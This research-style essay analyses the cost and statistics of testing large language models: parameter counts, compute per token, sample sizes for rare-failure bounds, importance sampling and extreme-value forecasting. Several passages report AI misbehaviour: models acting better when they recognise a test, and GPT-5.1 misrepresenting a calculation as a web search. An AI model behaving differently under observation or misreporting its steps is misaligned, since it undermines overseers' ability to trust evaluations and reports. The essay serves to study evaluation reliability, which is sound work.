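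The first forecast looks right if Li's line is used to estimate the size of both GPT-4 and the later models. It puts Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 at 3.0, 2.2 and 2.1 trillion parameters, three to five times its estimate for GPT-4. These estimates exceed GPT-4's leaked size of 1.8 trillion by only a small margin, and all three uncertainty ranges include values below it. Open-weight models took longer to pass 1.8 trillion. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in Li's calibration set, has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3 exceeded GPT-4's leaked size only in July 2026.

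Elon Musk, the owner of Grok's developer, xAI, is unusual in discussing model sizes. He said in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have six trillion parameters, double the base model of Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). That implies about three trillion for the older models, 50% more than Li's estimates. xAI's production model then got smaller too. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) described a new 1.5-trillion-parameter model as about three times the size of the one in production, which must therefore have had roughly half a trillion. In April 2026 Musk said that models of six and ten trillion parameters were in training. Grok 5 had still not appeared by early December.

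Li's highest estimate is for GPT-5.5 Pro, slightly above the 4.7 trillion parameters estimated for GPT-5.5 (range 1.5 to 15 trillion). Claude Fable 5 is next at 3.5 trillion (1.1 to 11 trillion). In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it* that MiniMax was building an open model with 2.7 trillion parameters. Erdil's second forecast runs until 2028, and growth of less than tenfold still looks likely, because a ten-trillion-parameter Grok would be about three times the size of Grok 3.

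By contrast, the market research firm Omdia found in its spring 2026 report that frontier models had grown only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold from 2019 to 2021, according to Cyprus Mail. Omdia links the slowdown to agents, which get part of their performance from tools instead of from a larger network.

Much of the disagreement could come from the choice of starting point. Some early mixture-of-experts models had a huge number of parameters but did little arithmetic per token. Google's GShard had more than 600 billion parameters in 2020, according to the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). Google's Switch Transformer had 1.6 trillion in January 2021, as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro had five years later.

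| From | To | Growth in total size per year |
|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer, 2021 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | none |
| GPT-4, 2023 (estimated) | Kimi K3, 2026 | 1.1× |
| GShard, 2020 | Kimi K3, 2026 | at most 1.3× |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Kimi K3, 2026 | 1.6× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | Kimi K3, 2026 | 2.6× |

A series that begins with the very large models of 2021 and ends before Kimi K3 could easily show model size growing 5% a year, while one that begins at the low point of 2024 shows it more than doubling annually. Neither rate helps much in predicting the cost of a test, because both describe total size.

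### What training compute predicts for the cost of a token

The Chinchilla rule links active size to training compute. If a developer uses *k* training tokens per parameter, then *D* = *kN*, and

$$C = 6ND = 6kN^2, \qquad N = \sqrt{\frac{C}{6k}}$$

Size grows with the square root of compute. Training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, so *N*, and with it the 2*N* FLOP per token, should grow by √5, or about 2.2-fold. Each dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance as the year before, which leaves

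$$\frac{2.24}{1.49} \approx 1.5$$

On these assumptions, the compute needed to process a token rises by half every year, so a fixed set of tests takes about 11 times as much compute after six years. The compute for the tests would still shrink relative to training compute, because it grows only as the square root of training compute.

A forecast by the consultancy Gartner (2026) gives a similar figure for the chip side. Gartner expects the cost of running a one-trillion-parameter model to fall by more than 90% between 2025 and 2030, an improvement of at least 1.58-fold a year.

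The prediction for active size is much less accurate. With *k* = 20, the formula gives 2.9 trillion active parameters for GPT-6 Astra, which was trained with roughly 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. OpenAI has not published the real number, but open-weight models have far fewer active parameters than the formula gives for their training compute. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The formula gives 160 billion active parameters for that much compute, and Kimi K2 has a fifth as many. Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters out of a trillion and was trained for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). At 40% utilisation, that is about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, for which the formula gives about 410 billion active parameters,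 more than eight times the real number.

The constant *k* is the weak point. Kimi K2 was trained on about 15 tokens per total parameter, close to the Chinchilla ratio of 20, but 475 per active parameter. The Chinchilla ratio came from dense models, which use every parameter for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, total parameters determine how much knowledge the model can store, while only the active ones determine the arithmetic per token.

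Among open-weight models, active size has not risen steadily. The Grok-1 figures below come from the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, an online table of open-weight models, and the last row comes from *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source models.

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | March 2024 | 314 billion | 79 billion | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
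| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | Erdil |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | *Kimi K2* |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | *Kimi K2* |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Moonshot AI |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 688 billion | 33 billion | *A.X K2 Technical Report* |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | Franzen |
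| K2-Horizon 375B | November 2026 | 375 billion | 23 billion | *K2-Horizon* |

The arithmetic per token fell almost fourfold in the two years between Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K3. Chips also got cheaper, so the cost of the arithmetic per token fell eight- to ninefold, whereas the prediction was that it would more than double. Similarly, Mistral Large 4 has eight times as many parameters as Large 2 but does 60% less arithmetic per token.

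That drop came mostly from the switch to mixture of experts, which a developer can make only once. Between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, active parameters rose 3.2-fold in a year, faster than total size and faster than the square-root rule predicts. Other developers have kept active parameters between 20 and 50 billion, and their models are not obviously less capable as a result. K2-Horizon 375B ranked first or second among the open-weight models on most coding and agent benchmarks in its developers' comparison. That comparison apparently left out Kimi K3, which scores higher than one of the models that beat K2-Horizon.

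Cost also limits model size. Erdil calculated that 2024 hardware could serve a model of about 100 trillion parameters, 50 times the size of GPT-4, at 10–20 tokens per second for around $3,000 per million output tokens. That begins to approach the cost of hiring a person. He guessed that most customers would do better with a model of one to ten trillion parameters and longer reasoning. Testing such a model would cost less per token than testing a very large one, but each test would use more tokens.

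### Memory and who can host a test

Kimi K3 does about as much arithmetic per token as a dense model of 104 billion parameters, but the server has to hold all 2.8 trillion in memory because the next token may need any of the experts. Moonshot AI stores most of the parameters in four bits each, so the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. They alone would need 18 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while a dense model of 104 billion parameters in the same format would fit on one.

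Total size affects speed as well. If the router spreads tokens evenly and independently, the chance that a batch of *b* tokens leaves a given expert unused is

$$\left(1 - \frac{16}{896}\right)^b$$

The chance that a given expert goes unused is 98% for a single token but under half a percent for 300 tokens. A server handling 300 requests at once must therefore read nearly all the experts from memory at every step, and each expert processes only about five tokens.

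Kimi K3's experts need a batch 56 times as large as a dense model does to keep the chips calculating instead of waiting. With four-bit parameters and the H100's memory speed, a dense model needs about 76 simultaneous requests, while Kimi K3's experts need over 4,000, or about 66 per chip on a cluster of 64. This rough calculation ignores the cache and communication between chips, but it helps explain why Moonshot AI recommends hosting the model on at least 64 accelerators. A single server with eight Nvidia B300 chips has enough memory to hold the weights, and the model card lists one as compatible.

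Few evaluators have thousands of tests to run at once. An evaluator that rents 64 chips to run 50 agents pays at least $128 an hour, even at the older H100's price of $2 per chip-hour, and leaves most of the arithmetic capacity idle. Buying tokens from a provider that pools many customers' requests is usually cheaper, although Kimi K3's output price is about 130 times the cost of the arithmetic on an H100 running at full speed. Prices like these already limit testing. For one coding benchmark, Moonshot AI compared Kimi K2 with Claude 4 Sonnet but not with the larger Claude 4 Opus, because Opus would have cost too much to run.

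Some tests require the evaluator to host the model, for example to read its internal activity or to keep the questions secret from the developer. Whether an evaluator can run these tests depends on the model's total size. K2-Horizon 375B fits on a single server with eight H100s at one byte per parameter, but Kimi K3 does not fit even at half a byte.

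## How many tests are needed

Nobody can test a language model on every possible input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible 100-token prompts is

$$\left(10^5\right)^{100} = 10^{500}$$

Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, but the meaningful ones are still too many to test. If only one prompt in 10<sup>400</sup> were meaningful, 10<sup>100</sup> would remain, and current models accept prompts thousands of times as long.

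Small networks have the same problem. The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are 28 by 28 pixels, and each pixel has one of 256 shades of grey. The number of possible images is

$$256^{784} \approx 10^{1{,}888}$$

A network with 100,000 parameters can classify these digits well, using about 2 × 10<sup>5</sup> FLOP per image. With 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, roughly the training compute of GPT-6 Astra, it could be tested on 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> images, or about one in every 10<sup>1,866</sup> possible images.

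Exhaustive testing was already impossible before models grew. Growth increased the compute needed for each sample. A 500-token answer from Kimi K3 takes about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP, roughly 500 million times as much as reading one digit. Growth also widened the range of uses to sample. A few thousand images of real handwriting show fairly well how a digit reader does its one job. People ask the same language model for tax advice, medical advice and working software, so a sample has to cover all of these uses.

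The number of samples an evaluator needs depends on how rare a failure the evaluator wants to rule out.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a randomly drawn use with probability *p*, and an evaluator runs *n* independent tests drawn from the same uses. The chance that the model passes all of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

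$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, an evaluator who sees no failures in *n* tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. A thousand tests without a failure put the rate below 0.3%, and three million put it below one in a million. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/*n*.

The rule applies only when no test fails. After one failure the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and after two to 6.3/*n*. To be likely to pass, a model therefore needs a failure rate well below the one being claimed. If its true failure rate is one in two million, it has only a 22% chance of completing three million tests without a failure. For a 95% chance, the rate would have to be about one in 58 million.

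Measuring a failure rate takes more tests than showing that it is below a given limit. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard formula *n* ≈ *p*/*ε*², where *n* is the number of samples, *p* is the failure rate and *ε* is the standard error. Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within a tenth of its value takes 10 million samples. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 samples with no failures.

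### The price of a one-in-a-million claim

At Kimi K3's price of $15 per million output tokens, a 500-token answer costs 0.75 cents, so three million answers cost $22,500. A million-token agent run costs up to $15, so three million runs cost up to $45 million, though the actual cost would be lower because many of the tokens are cheaper input tokens. The computation for these runs would cost about $3.5 million on rented H100s running at a tenth of their rated speed.

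But people query language models billions of times a day, according to Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They cite a 2025 news report of more than two billion daily prompts for ChatGPT alone, and use has probably grown since. At two billion prompts a day, a failure rate of one in a million would mean 2,000 failures a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests | Cost with short answers | Cost with long agent runs, at most | Failures per day at 2 billion uses |
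|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $225 | $450,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $22,500 | $45 million | 2,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | $2.25 million | $4.5 billion | 20 |
| 1 in 2 billion | 6 billion | $45 million | $90 billion | 1 |

ChatGPT users send three million prompts in a little over two minutes. To show that a model fails less than once a day, an evaluator needs three days' worth of traffic without a failure, at any traffic level, because 3/*n* must be less than 1 divided by the number of daily uses. The number of tests needed therefore grows with the number of users, and model size affects only the price of each test.

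Testing for very rare failures can also take about as much compute as training. Training Grok 4 took as much compute as 2.4 billion long runs would. If none of those runs failed, they would rule out failure rates above about one in 800 million. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) argues that even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times with more than a billion users running agents continuously.

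These prices exclude the cost of checking the answers, which may exceed the cost of producing them. A person cannot read three million answers, so another model has to grade them. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the evaluator needs twice as many tests. If the grader wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000, three million tests produce 300 false alarms. At a true failure rate of one in a million, people would have to sort through those false alarms to find about three real failures.

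### A bound from real conversations

OpenAI published a bound of this kind in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The company takes a user's conversation with an older model, removes the last reply and generates a replacement with the new model. GPT-5 Thinking, at high reasoning effort, then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases.

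For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered in advance the prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in real traffic above a certain rate. They then audited about 700,000 conversations from after the release and found none. By the rule of three, that would put the rate below 0.43 per 100,000. They claimed only 2.86 per 100,000, nearly seven times as much, because they did not assume that their audit catches every failure. They assumed that it catches any new behaviour that appears at least ten times, and they allowed for as many as ten new behaviours. The threshold is then the rate *θ* at which a behaviour would appear fewer than ten times with a probability of only 0.05/10:

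$$\Pr\left[\text{Binomial}(n, \theta) < 10\right] = 0.005 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta \approx \frac{20}{n}$$

In practice, then, the rule of three became a rule of twenty. Even this rule depends on the audit working as assumed, and the evidence for that is thin, because it consists of one fairly common behaviour. When the team audited earlier releases, it found "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the step as a search.

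OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's practical limit at behaviours that occur once in 200,000 messages. A rarer behaviour would appear at most three or four times in a sample of 700,000 messages, but could still occur up to 10,000 times in a day of two billion messages.

### What aircraft software and self-driving cars ran into

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing could not establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. If the requirement is at most one failure in a billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still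 take 340 years. Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become less frequent as programmers fix bugs, but found that these still required excessive testing.

Another proposal was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each fails once in 10,000 uses and their failures are independent, two fail together once in 100 million. Butler and Finelli questioned whether the failures would be independent. The same doubt applies when a developer uses a second language model to catch the first one's mistakes. Models trained on similar text may well fail on the same inputs, in which case multiplying their failure rates gives far too low an estimate of how often both fail.

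In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) distinguished between building a sufficiently reliable system and demonstrating that it is reliable. They wrote that the requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often beyond what engineers can demonstrate.

A short calculation shows how little a clean record proves by itself. Suppose an evaluator starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean tests, the probability that the next *m* uses are also clean is

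$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

When *m* = *n*, this probability is about one half. After three million tests without a failure, there is an even chance that the next three million uses, or two minutes of ChatGPT traffic, will also be without a failure. The chance of a full day without a failure is about 1 in 670.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock (2016), estimates how many miles self-driving cars would need to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. Measuring the fleet's death rate, or showing that it is slightly lower than that of human drivers, would take many more miles. The totals range from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, which would take existing test fleets tens or even hundreds of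 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide sufficient evidence of safety.

One participant in a December 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objected that nobody starts from ignorance. A carmaker takes many precautions before its cars go on the road, so the question should be how much the miles driven without incident add to its existing confidence. The participant conceded that strong claims are still hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence. That initial confidence is harder to justify for language models than for cars, because a car's engineers can point to redundant brakes and a specification, while little in a large network's design gives reason to expect only one failure in a billion uses.

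Language models can be tested in parallel and faster than real time, which is an advantage over cars and aircraft. A large data centre can run three million short prompts in an afternoon. For chat, at least, the number of tests is therefore less of an obstacle than it was for Butler and Finelli. It is harder to make sure that the tests satisfy the assumptions in the derivation.

### When a clean record misleads

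The derivation needs independent tests. Three million tests made up of 1,000 prompts, each run 3,000 times, contain only 1,000 draws from the range of possible prompts. If the results of repeats on the same prompt have a correlation *ρ*, the tests are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (r-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, where *r* is the number of repeats per prompt. With *ρ* = 0.5, the three million tests are worth about 2,000.

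Failures of language models do cluster in this way. Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. They ran three small models on every version and counted an error only when most of several attempts were wrong. In one problem, 82% of the errors made by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. In another, 81% of those made by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite occurred when an area was 35, because the model kept getting 35 × 43 wrong. A test set that left out that area would have missed most of the model's failures on that problem, however often the evaluator repeated the test.

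The tests must also resemble the model's actual use. OpenAI's older method was to collect prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved and count how often the new model misbehaved on them. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of extremist content in real traffic rose about 18-fold, from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies. On the collected prompts, the rate was zero for both models. Williams and colleagues found that when the real rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the collected prompts.

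Replaying conversations also has gaps. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in the predicted rates, but for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 the prediction was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one, which they expect to fix. They don't expect old conversations to represent new kinds of use, such as what people do once a model gets a new tool. Outside evaluators have no access to the traffic. But when the team instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

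Agents are harder to sample because their behaviour depends on files, websites and programs that have changed since the original session. Running an untested agent on the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a judging model shown a real and a simulated session side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, after the researchers gave the imitating model the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and some other aids.

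A deliberate attacker doesn't draw prompts at random. *SCARCE* (2026) models the users of a system as a mostly benign population with a small adversarial fraction *η*, so the overall failure rate is

$$p = (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{benign}} + \eta\,p_{\text{attack}}$$

If one user in 100,000 is an attacker and a tenth of the attacks succeed, attacks alone produce one failure per million uses. Three million tests with benign prompts provide no information about that rate. Attackers also change their methods as they learn what works, so *p*<sub>attack</sub> changes after an evaluator measures it.

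Perhaps the most problematic assumption is that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own sessions and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9–100% of the records from conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real traffic. Tests were often recognizable by their format, such as a request to produce a file called solution.py. In 1.2–26.8% of cases from misalignment evaluations, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, compared with 0.018% of cases from real traffic.

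If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, the rule of three correctly bounds its failure rate in tests but not in use, and adding more tests of the same kind does not help. Replayed conversations help, because GPT-5.2 identified them as tests about as rarely as it did real traffic. However, they contain few of the dangerous situations that developers write artificial tests to cover.

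### Asking the same question again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, measures how often the best models get easy questions right every time. It has 544 prompts that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as one asking how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four close variants.

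The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8% (range 80.5–92.4%). Each of the five solved every family at least once, so the whole shortfall came from inconsistency. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less than it did on text.

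Some of the decline is arithmetic. A model that is right on 97% of independent tries gets four in a row right 89% of the time and a hundred in a row right 5% of the time. The exam also doesn't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because each family started from a prompt that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. This favors prompts that models tend to fail. The exam is also small, so even if the families were a random sample of easy questions, a perfect consistent score on all 136 would only put the failure rate below about 2%.

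Repeating a test changes the results more when the requests are harmful. Angell and colleagues sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five small open-weight models, without using any trick to get around the safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. The figure for Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Repetition also changed the ranking of the models. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until the number of samples reached about 1,000.

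Rare failures matter more when a user wants the harmful answer, because that user can keep trying where an ordinary user would ask once. If each try has a one in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 tries have a 63% chance of at least one success. An evaluator with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between testing more prompts and repeating each one more often. More prompts give a better estimate of the average failure rate, because repeated runs of the same prompt tend to give similar results, but repeats are better for finding prompts that fail occasionally. As a compromise, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes running every prompt a few times, ranking those that have not yet failed by their similarity to those that have, and spending the remaining budget on the highest-ranked prompts.

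### Searching for failures

With random sampling, nearly all tests cover uses that go well. If an evaluator can guess where failures are, a search can find them with far fewer tests. Some search methods can also estimate the failure rate.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato et al., 2018) found catastrophic failures and estimated their rate in minutes to hours instead of days, using simulated driving and a simulated walking robot. A robust agent fails too rarely to show which starting situations are dangerous, so the method learns this from related but less robust agents, which fail much more often. It then tests the robust agent mostly in those situations and corrects the estimated failure rate for that selection. This works to the extent that the robust agent fails in the same situations as the less robust ones, only less often. The method would miss a failure that appears only in the more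 robust agent, and stronger language models may well have such failures.

The correction is called importance sampling. Let *P* be the distribution of real uses and *Q* a distribution that the evaluator has tilted towards failures. The estimate from *k* samples drawn from *Q* is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where *h*(*x*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If *Q* makes some failure 1,000 times as likely as *P* does, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure.

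Kim and colleagues start from a uniform *Q* over their mathematics problems and shift it, round by round, towards the numbers that have caused errors. This cut the required runs 156-fold in the best case, which was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on the problem with the number 35. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on another problem, the reduction was between 4- and 16-fold. It was largest when the answer came from a majority vote of many attempts, since voting removes scattered errors and leaves the clustered ones. The method does not speed up the search for the first failure, because a round without any failures leaves *Q* unchanged. The results therefore cover only combinations of model and problem with enough failures to learn from. On those, the method revealed differences that are not visible in ordinary scores. For example, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate on the same problem had failure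 rates that differed 2.4-fold.

Angell and colleagues alter the model instead of the prompts, adding a fixed vector to its internal values that makes it more willing to answer harmful requests. They then sample from the altered model and weight each answer by how probable it would have been under the original model. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from direct sampling. With 500 samples, they could measure a failure probability of about one in 10,000 for a single request, where direct sampling would most likely have produced no failures. The method requires access to the model's internals, which in practice limits it to the developer, or to anyone if the model is open-weight.

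Importance sampling is unreliable when the altered model, *Q*, almost never produces some harmful answer that the original occasionally does. The estimate is then usually too low, but far too high on the rare occasions when that answer appears. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* calls this under-coverage. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. They periodically shift the budget to the unfinished answers that look most likely to end in a failure, judging by the model's internal activity.

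Wu and Hilton, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), compared importance sampling with a method that needs no example of the failure. Both methods estimated how often a small language model, given random prompts of a certain kind, would choose a particular next token that was too rare to appear in ordinary sampling. Their importance sampling searched for prompts that make the token likely. The other method fitted a distribution to the scores that the model computes for each token on ordinary prompts, then calculated how much of the distribution lay beyond the point where the model would choose the rare token. On two small models, the average error score was 2.2–3.3 for importance sampling and 3.8–6.1 for the fitted distributions. Guessing the same constant every time scored 6.5 and 6.9.

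Producing a single token is a much simpler behavior than helping a user make a weapon, but even a search for inputs that trigger one token can fail completely. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which tries to estimate probabilities from 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−9</sup>, reports that importance sampling over prompts often finds no triggering input for the rarest targets. It then returns an estimate of zero, the same result a developer would see for a safe model.

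A better approach for very rare events is to break them into stages. If a failure has degrees, an evaluator can define events *F*<sub>1</sub>, *F*<sub>2</sub> and so on, each more severe than the last and contained in it, and multiply:

$$P(F_m) = P(F_1) \times P(F_2 \mid F_1) \times \cdots \times P(F_m \mid F_{m-1})$$

A one-in-a-million probability can be split into six stages with a probability of one in ten each, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate each stage. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method to study overlong answers and, in open-weight models, endless repetition, with as few as 200 evaluations. The method needs only prompts and replies, so they could also apply it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, they generated the prompts from random numbers, so their probabilities can be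 used to compare models but not to estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

The length of an answer is easy to measure on a scale, but many of the failures that worry developers have no obvious near misses. For example, an agent may behave perfectly until it deletes a customer's database. *SCARCE* tries to learn a measure of closeness to failure from data, using the internal activity of a model that classifies harmful text. If the measure is poor, the stages won't bring the tests closer to failure.

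Most automated searches in use today, known as automated red teaming, only look for failures. One model writes prompts, another grades the replies, and the search builds on the prompts that cause failures. Eshra and colleagues point out that this shows where and how a model fails but not how often. A search may find failures so contrived that no user would ever trigger them, or miss common ones because it started in the wrong place. Automated red teaming is still the better tool when a single failure would be unacceptable, because the evaluator then needs only one example.

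### Forecasting from a small sample

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Anthropic, proposes a way to predict failures that have not yet occurred in testing. The method measures each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that draws a refusal every time in a normal test may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 or one in a million. These probabilities are informative even when no test has failed, and the highest of them rise in a regular pattern as the sample gets larger.

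For each prompt with elicitation probability *p*, the method computes a score

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts that under fairly general conditions the highest scores in a sample rise linearly with the logarithm of the sample size. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

Suppose, for example, that the riskiest prompt in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10<sup>−6</sup>, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts is therefore forecast to draw a dangerous answer about once in 60 tries, although no prompt in the test did so more than once in 10,000.

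Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using samples of up to 1,000 prompts and simulated deployments of up to 90,000. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all settings. The forecasts underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the prompts. In most of these experiments, a "dangerous answer" was one fixed sentence or keyword, whose probability the researchers could compute directly. When they had to sample whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they still predicted correctly three times out of four whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

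Even with an error of up to a factor of ten, a forecast gives useful warning to a developer who would otherwise see only a clean test. The bigger worry is how far the forecasts have to extrapolate. The experiments cover at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a single day of ChatGPT traffic takes more than six. Jones and colleagues think the line continues, which may be right, but nobody has an easy way to check. A straight line through the ten highest scores also cannot reveal a separate cluster of failures that contributed nothing to those ten, like the errors with the number 35. The forecasts further assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that attackers do not adapt.

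Angell and colleagues later addressed some of this. Computing elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so they use importance sampling instead. They then use extreme value theory to predict average and worst-case harm on untested prompts. They also found that harmless rewording of a request can change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude, so a test set with one wording per request can miss the riskiest wording.

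*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the model so that a fixed method can forecast its worst risk score accurately. It splits each set of training tasks into a small part, used to make the forecast, and a large part that stands in for deployment. If this worked for frontier models, a small test could support a claim about a much larger deployment. But a developer would need good reason to trust the risk score, because the training makes only that score predictable, and failures that the score does not reflect could remain as abrupt as before.

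## How long each test has become

The cost of testing can rise even when an evaluator runs few tests, because each test takes far more tokens than it did two years ago. When FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, came out in November 2024, its creators limited each conversation to 10,000 tokens. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, allowed 100,000 tokens per problem by spring 2025 and a million by November 2025. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) then allowed 10 million, a thousand times the original limit.

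Tests have become longer partly because reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Epoch AI found in June 2025 that models' responses to benchmark questions were getting longer. Agents have also lengthened tests, because they can keep working on a task for as long as the budget allows. *RL for LLMs* (2026), a set of lecture slides by the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, gives a rough timeline. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, worked for seconds and its successor o3 for minutes. The model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad worked for hours, and current agents can work for days or weeks.

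### Bigger tasks, or more compute on the same task

Token counts can rise because models are doing larger tasks, which would also take a person longer, or because they use more compute on tasks of the same size. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates the two by measuring a model's cost as a fraction of what a person would cost. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour. If a model costs $1 to run on a one-hour task and $10 on a ten-hour task, it costs 1% as much as the person both times, and only the task size has changed. If a new model costs $10 on the one-hour task, the fraction rises to 10% because the model is using more compute on the same task.

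The usual measure of a job's size is a time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task typically takes a person. A model with a two-hour time horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes.

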